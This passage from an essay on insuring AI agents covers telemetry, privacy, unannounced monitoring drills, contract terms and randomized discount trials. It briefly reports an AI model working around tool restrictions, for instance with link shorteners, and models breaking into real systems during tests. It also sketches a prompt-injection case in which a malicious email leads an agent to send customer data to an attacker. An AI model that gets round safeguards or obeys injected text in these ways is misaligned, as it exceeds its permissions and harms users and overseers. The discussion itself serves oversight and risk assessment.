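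The order of events can matter more than the totals. Most of the behaviour described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) was what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. For instance, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A count of blocked requests might show one block followed by normal activity, so an insurer would learn more from what the agent did immediately after the block.

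Tool records could also help an insurer check whether an agent follows a safety principle called the "rule of two". Trout and his co-authors explain that an agent should have at most two of three powers: handling input from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, look up customers' details and send them to the attacker. The records might show that an agent has gained the third power since the policy began.

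One provider's data may also be incomplete. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. A model that runs on a company's own computers would not appear in any provider's records. If the provider reports 600,000 requests and the agent handled a million conversations, the insurer should ask how the rest were handled.

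The company's own logs can fill such gaps, as long as neither the agent nor its operators can edit them. In the cyber incidents it investigated in 2026, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. An insurer should not count on every agent behaving that way, so it could require the company to copy the logs to storage the agent cannot access.

### Privacy, trade secrets and conflicts of interest

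Conversations with a bank's AI agent may reveal people's debts, illnesses or divorces. For pricing, an insurer usually needs only totals, such as how many large payments the agent made and how many of those a person had approved. The bank could keep the full conversations and let the insurer inspect them only after a claim or, with names removed, in a small random check. But totals rarely show whether an answer was wrong.

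Telemetry can also reveal trade secrets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes in its list the structure of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its agent. These instructions may contain the company's pricing rules or its method for judging loan applications, and the insurer may also cover its competitors. A provider could instead check the instructions for agreed safeguards, such as a limit on refunds, and report only whether they are present.

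Even a company with nothing to hide may worry, as lawyers do after cyber attacks, that detailed monitoring records will help someone sue it. Monitoring could therefore reduce the number of people harmed but increase what the company has to pay when harm occurs. If a discount doesn't outweigh that worry, the company may choose not to monitor.

Providers have their own reasons to shape the data. Many insurers may exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, so the insurer has to establish whether the model or the company's own settings caused a loss. The provider holds part of the evidence, and might face a lawsuit if the answer is the model. It could also charge for the data or give an insurer it has a partnership with better access than others. Trout and his co-authors suggest that investigators could rerun the same prompts on the model without the company's additions, which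 would provide a check on the provider's account. (The paper's long list of authors includes employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be two of the main suppliers of this telemetry.)

### Drills that nobody announces

Telemetry can show that a monitor is running. To test whether it detects problems and whether anyone responds, an insurer could plant harmless problems and measure how long detection and response take. As with fire drills, the insured company would know that tests were coming but not when.

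For a bank's customer service agent, the insurer's tester could plant several kinds of event during the year:

- a request from a test account for a refund above the agent's limit
- a fake customer record that no legitimate task would require the agent to open
- a payment that a human reviewer ought to reject
- a false result from one agent, to see whether the other agents that rely on it spread the error

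The last is a form of chaos testing, in which engineers introduce faults into a system to see whether it contains them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends it for systems with several agents. The rejected-payment drill addresses the problem with approval records, because a reviewer who approves everything will also approve the planted payment.

The tester knows exactly when each event began, which is often unclear in a real incident. The insurer can therefore measure how long it takes for someone to notice, for the harmful activity to stop, and for the insurer to hear about it. The insurer should count an event that nobody notices as a failure. If it averaged only the events that were noticed, a company could look fast even if it detected just one event in ten, as long as it did so within a minute.

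A company cannot pass such a drill just by having a written policy that promises a response within an hour. It could still try to prepare only for the test. If every planted request comes from the same test account, its engineers can write a rule that flags that account. The tester should vary the accounts, amounts, methods and times, including nights and weekends.

A company could also detect every drill by flagging almost everything. Suppose its agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Checking those 100 false alarms at five minutes each would take staff more than eight hours a day, so they would probably start closing alerts unread. The insurer should also limit false alarms or measure how much ordinary work the monitor interrupts.

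A perfect record in a few drills is weak evidence of reliable detection. If a company catches all of five planted events, the 95% lower confidence limit on its true detection rate is only 55%. If it catches all of 20, the limit is 86%. These limits apply only to events like the planted ones. Twenty drills a year may be too many for a small business, but much of the work could be automated, and companies on the same platform could share some drills that test the platform safeguards they have in common.

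The drills must not cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The false police tip came from an automated test that used real websites. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A drill should therefore use only accounts, records and money set aside for it. At least one person at the company who is not on the team under test should know about the drill and be able to stop it.

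Fast responses could justify a large discount. In the earlier example of a bank's agent, the average incident cost $4,000 and the premium was $62,400. If the bank stopped incidents early enough to halve their average cost, the same formula would halve the premium. The insurer would first need evidence that companies that respond quickly in drills also have cheaper incidents, and until then it should offer a much smaller discount.

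### Contract terms that support the discount

Customers take monitoring more seriously if they pay part of each loss. In the first section's example, a measure saved $20,000 a year in insured losses and $8,000 in the firm's own uninsured losses. The insurer had to catch about 17% of firms that faked the measure to make adopting it more profitable than faking it. If the firm also had to bear a fifth of the insured losses, the measure would reduce its own losses by $12,000 a year, and the insurer would need to catch only about 11%.

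This also leaves the customer with less insurance. A small company may not be able to pay its share of a large loss, so the contract should cap that share. Customers may also stop reporting losses that fall entirely within their share. The insurer would then lose information about small failures that could have helped it anticipate larger ones, which is a reason to require reports of those losses without charging for them.

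A discount also needs to end when the safety practice does. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study had more claims once their insurer stopped recording them, and a company could likewise cut its monitoring staff once its premium is fixed for the year. The insurer could pay the discount monthly and reduce it if drill results worsen or the company turns off a safeguard.

A premium that changed after every test result would mostly reflect luck. A company that detects 90% of planted events has about a 65% chance of missing at least one over ten drills. The contract should use results from several months, give the company time to fix a problem, and limit how far the premium can move in a year. Otherwise the customer cannot budget, and an insurer that wants more money can find an excuse to raise the premium. The contract also needs a rule for missing telemetry. If the discount continues while no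 data arrive, a company that expects bad results can disconnect the monitor. But a company that has an ordinary technical fault should not lose any of its discount if it restores the connection within a few days.

Customers will sometimes describe their monitoring wrongly, as International Control Services did with its login protection before Travelers had the company's cyber policy cancelled. Cancelling a policy over an honest mistake is harsh on the customer and on anyone it has harmed. A proportionate remedy would reduce the claim payment by the same percentage as the premium shortfall. If the bank paid a premium of $62,400 because it said it had strong safeguards, but should have paid $69,333, the insurer would pay 90% of the bank's claim.

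That remedy is too weak to deter deliberate lies. On a $200,000 claim, the bank would lose $20,000. With a 2% chance of such a claim each year, the expected cost of lying is $400, while the lie saves about $6,900 in premium. The insurer should therefore keep the right to cancel for fraud, and could also make a customer that lied repay the discount with a penalty, even if the customer never makes a claim. If the two sides dispute whether a statement was a lie, telemetry can help settle it, for example by showing that a company switched off its filter the day after signing.

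A near miss is a failure that could have caused a loss but did not, such as a wrong payment that staff stopped in time. Experience with workplace insurance suggests that some customers will hide near misses if reporting them raises the premium. A 5% surcharge for three years on a $62,400 premium would cost the bank $9,360, which gives it a strong reason not to report an event that caused no harm. The contract could waive the surcharge if the customer reports the near miss within, say, a week of discovery and repairs the fault by an agreed date.

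This promise also has drawbacks. The insurer gives up information it could have used to price the policy, and some customers will describe real losses as near misses or send so many trivial reports that nobody reads them. The contract should define a near miss narrowly, and the insurer should not pay for each report. The protection should also end if the company leaves the fault unrepaired and it later causes a loss. Because the deadline starts at discovery, a company that took 72 days to notice a near miss would still be protected, so the discount for drill results would have to give companies a reason to notice sooner.

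An insurer's promise does not protect a company's reputation or stop someone from using a report in court. Trout and his co-authors admire NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports and protects the senders' privacy. But they think "no amount of cajoling" will persuade AI developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations, and they want governments to require some disclosure. They may be right about public databases, but a confidential report to an insurer is a smaller step, particularly for a business that uses AI without developing it. Insurers could find out fairly cheaply how many reports the promise brings in.

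### Varying the discount at random

An insurer could test whether a monitoring discount prevents losses by offering it to a randomly chosen half of its customers, then comparing losses between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not. The first group should include customers who turned the offer down, because counting only those who accepted would reintroduce self-selection.

For a yearly outcome that each customer either has or does not have, the number of customers needed in each group is approximately

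n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is the share of customers who have an incident without a discount, and p₂ is the same share with a discount. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

| What the insurer compares | Without the offer | With the offer | Customers needed in each group |
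|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year, if everyone accepts the offer | 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| Incidents in a year, if 40% accept it | 4% | 3.6% | 35,900 |
| Stopping one planted event within an hour | 50% | 70% | 90 |

An insurer with 1,000 customers would need more than ten years to detect the fall from 4% to 3%, even if all of them accepted the offer, and AI systems would have changed greatly by then. Low take-up would make the fall much harder to detect, because customers who decline the offer dilute the difference between the groups. A fault in one widely used model may also affect hundreds of customers at once. Those incidents would provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the insurer should divide each model provider's customers evenly between the groups.

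Ten insurers with about 1,060 customers each could together detect the fall from 4% to 3% in a year, if everyone accepted the offer and the insurers agreed on what counts as an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that antitrust law does not prevent US insurers from pooling claims data. The main obstacle is competition, because insurers have usually kept to themselves any data they think will help them price better in a new market. The paper argues that AI data lose value quickly, so insurers give up less by sharing them.

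Better monitoring finds more incidents, so a discount that reduces risk can appear to increase it. Suppose the discount reduces the yearly incident rate from 4% to 3% but also raises the share of incidents that companies notice from 60% to 90%. The recorded rate would rise from 2.4% to 2.7%. The insurers should keep the same basic logs for both groups and have investigators search a random sample of each for unreported incidents. They should also record what each incident cost, since a fast response may make incidents much cheaper without reducing their number.

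A small insurer can run the drill comparison in the table's last row on its own, with about 180 customers. Both groups would need the same drills, so that any difference between them reflects the discount. The comparison would not show whether faster responses reduce losses. Hard braking was a similar stand-in for car crashes, and drivers can brake hard less often without becoming safer. Insurers could use small trials to drop discounts that do not improve drill results, and save the pooled trial for those that do.

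Some regulators may object if an insurer charges similar customers different prices at random. The insurer could instead offer everyone the discount within two years and use a lottery to decide who gets it first. The comparison ends once everyone has the discount, so this design suits outcomes that change within a year.
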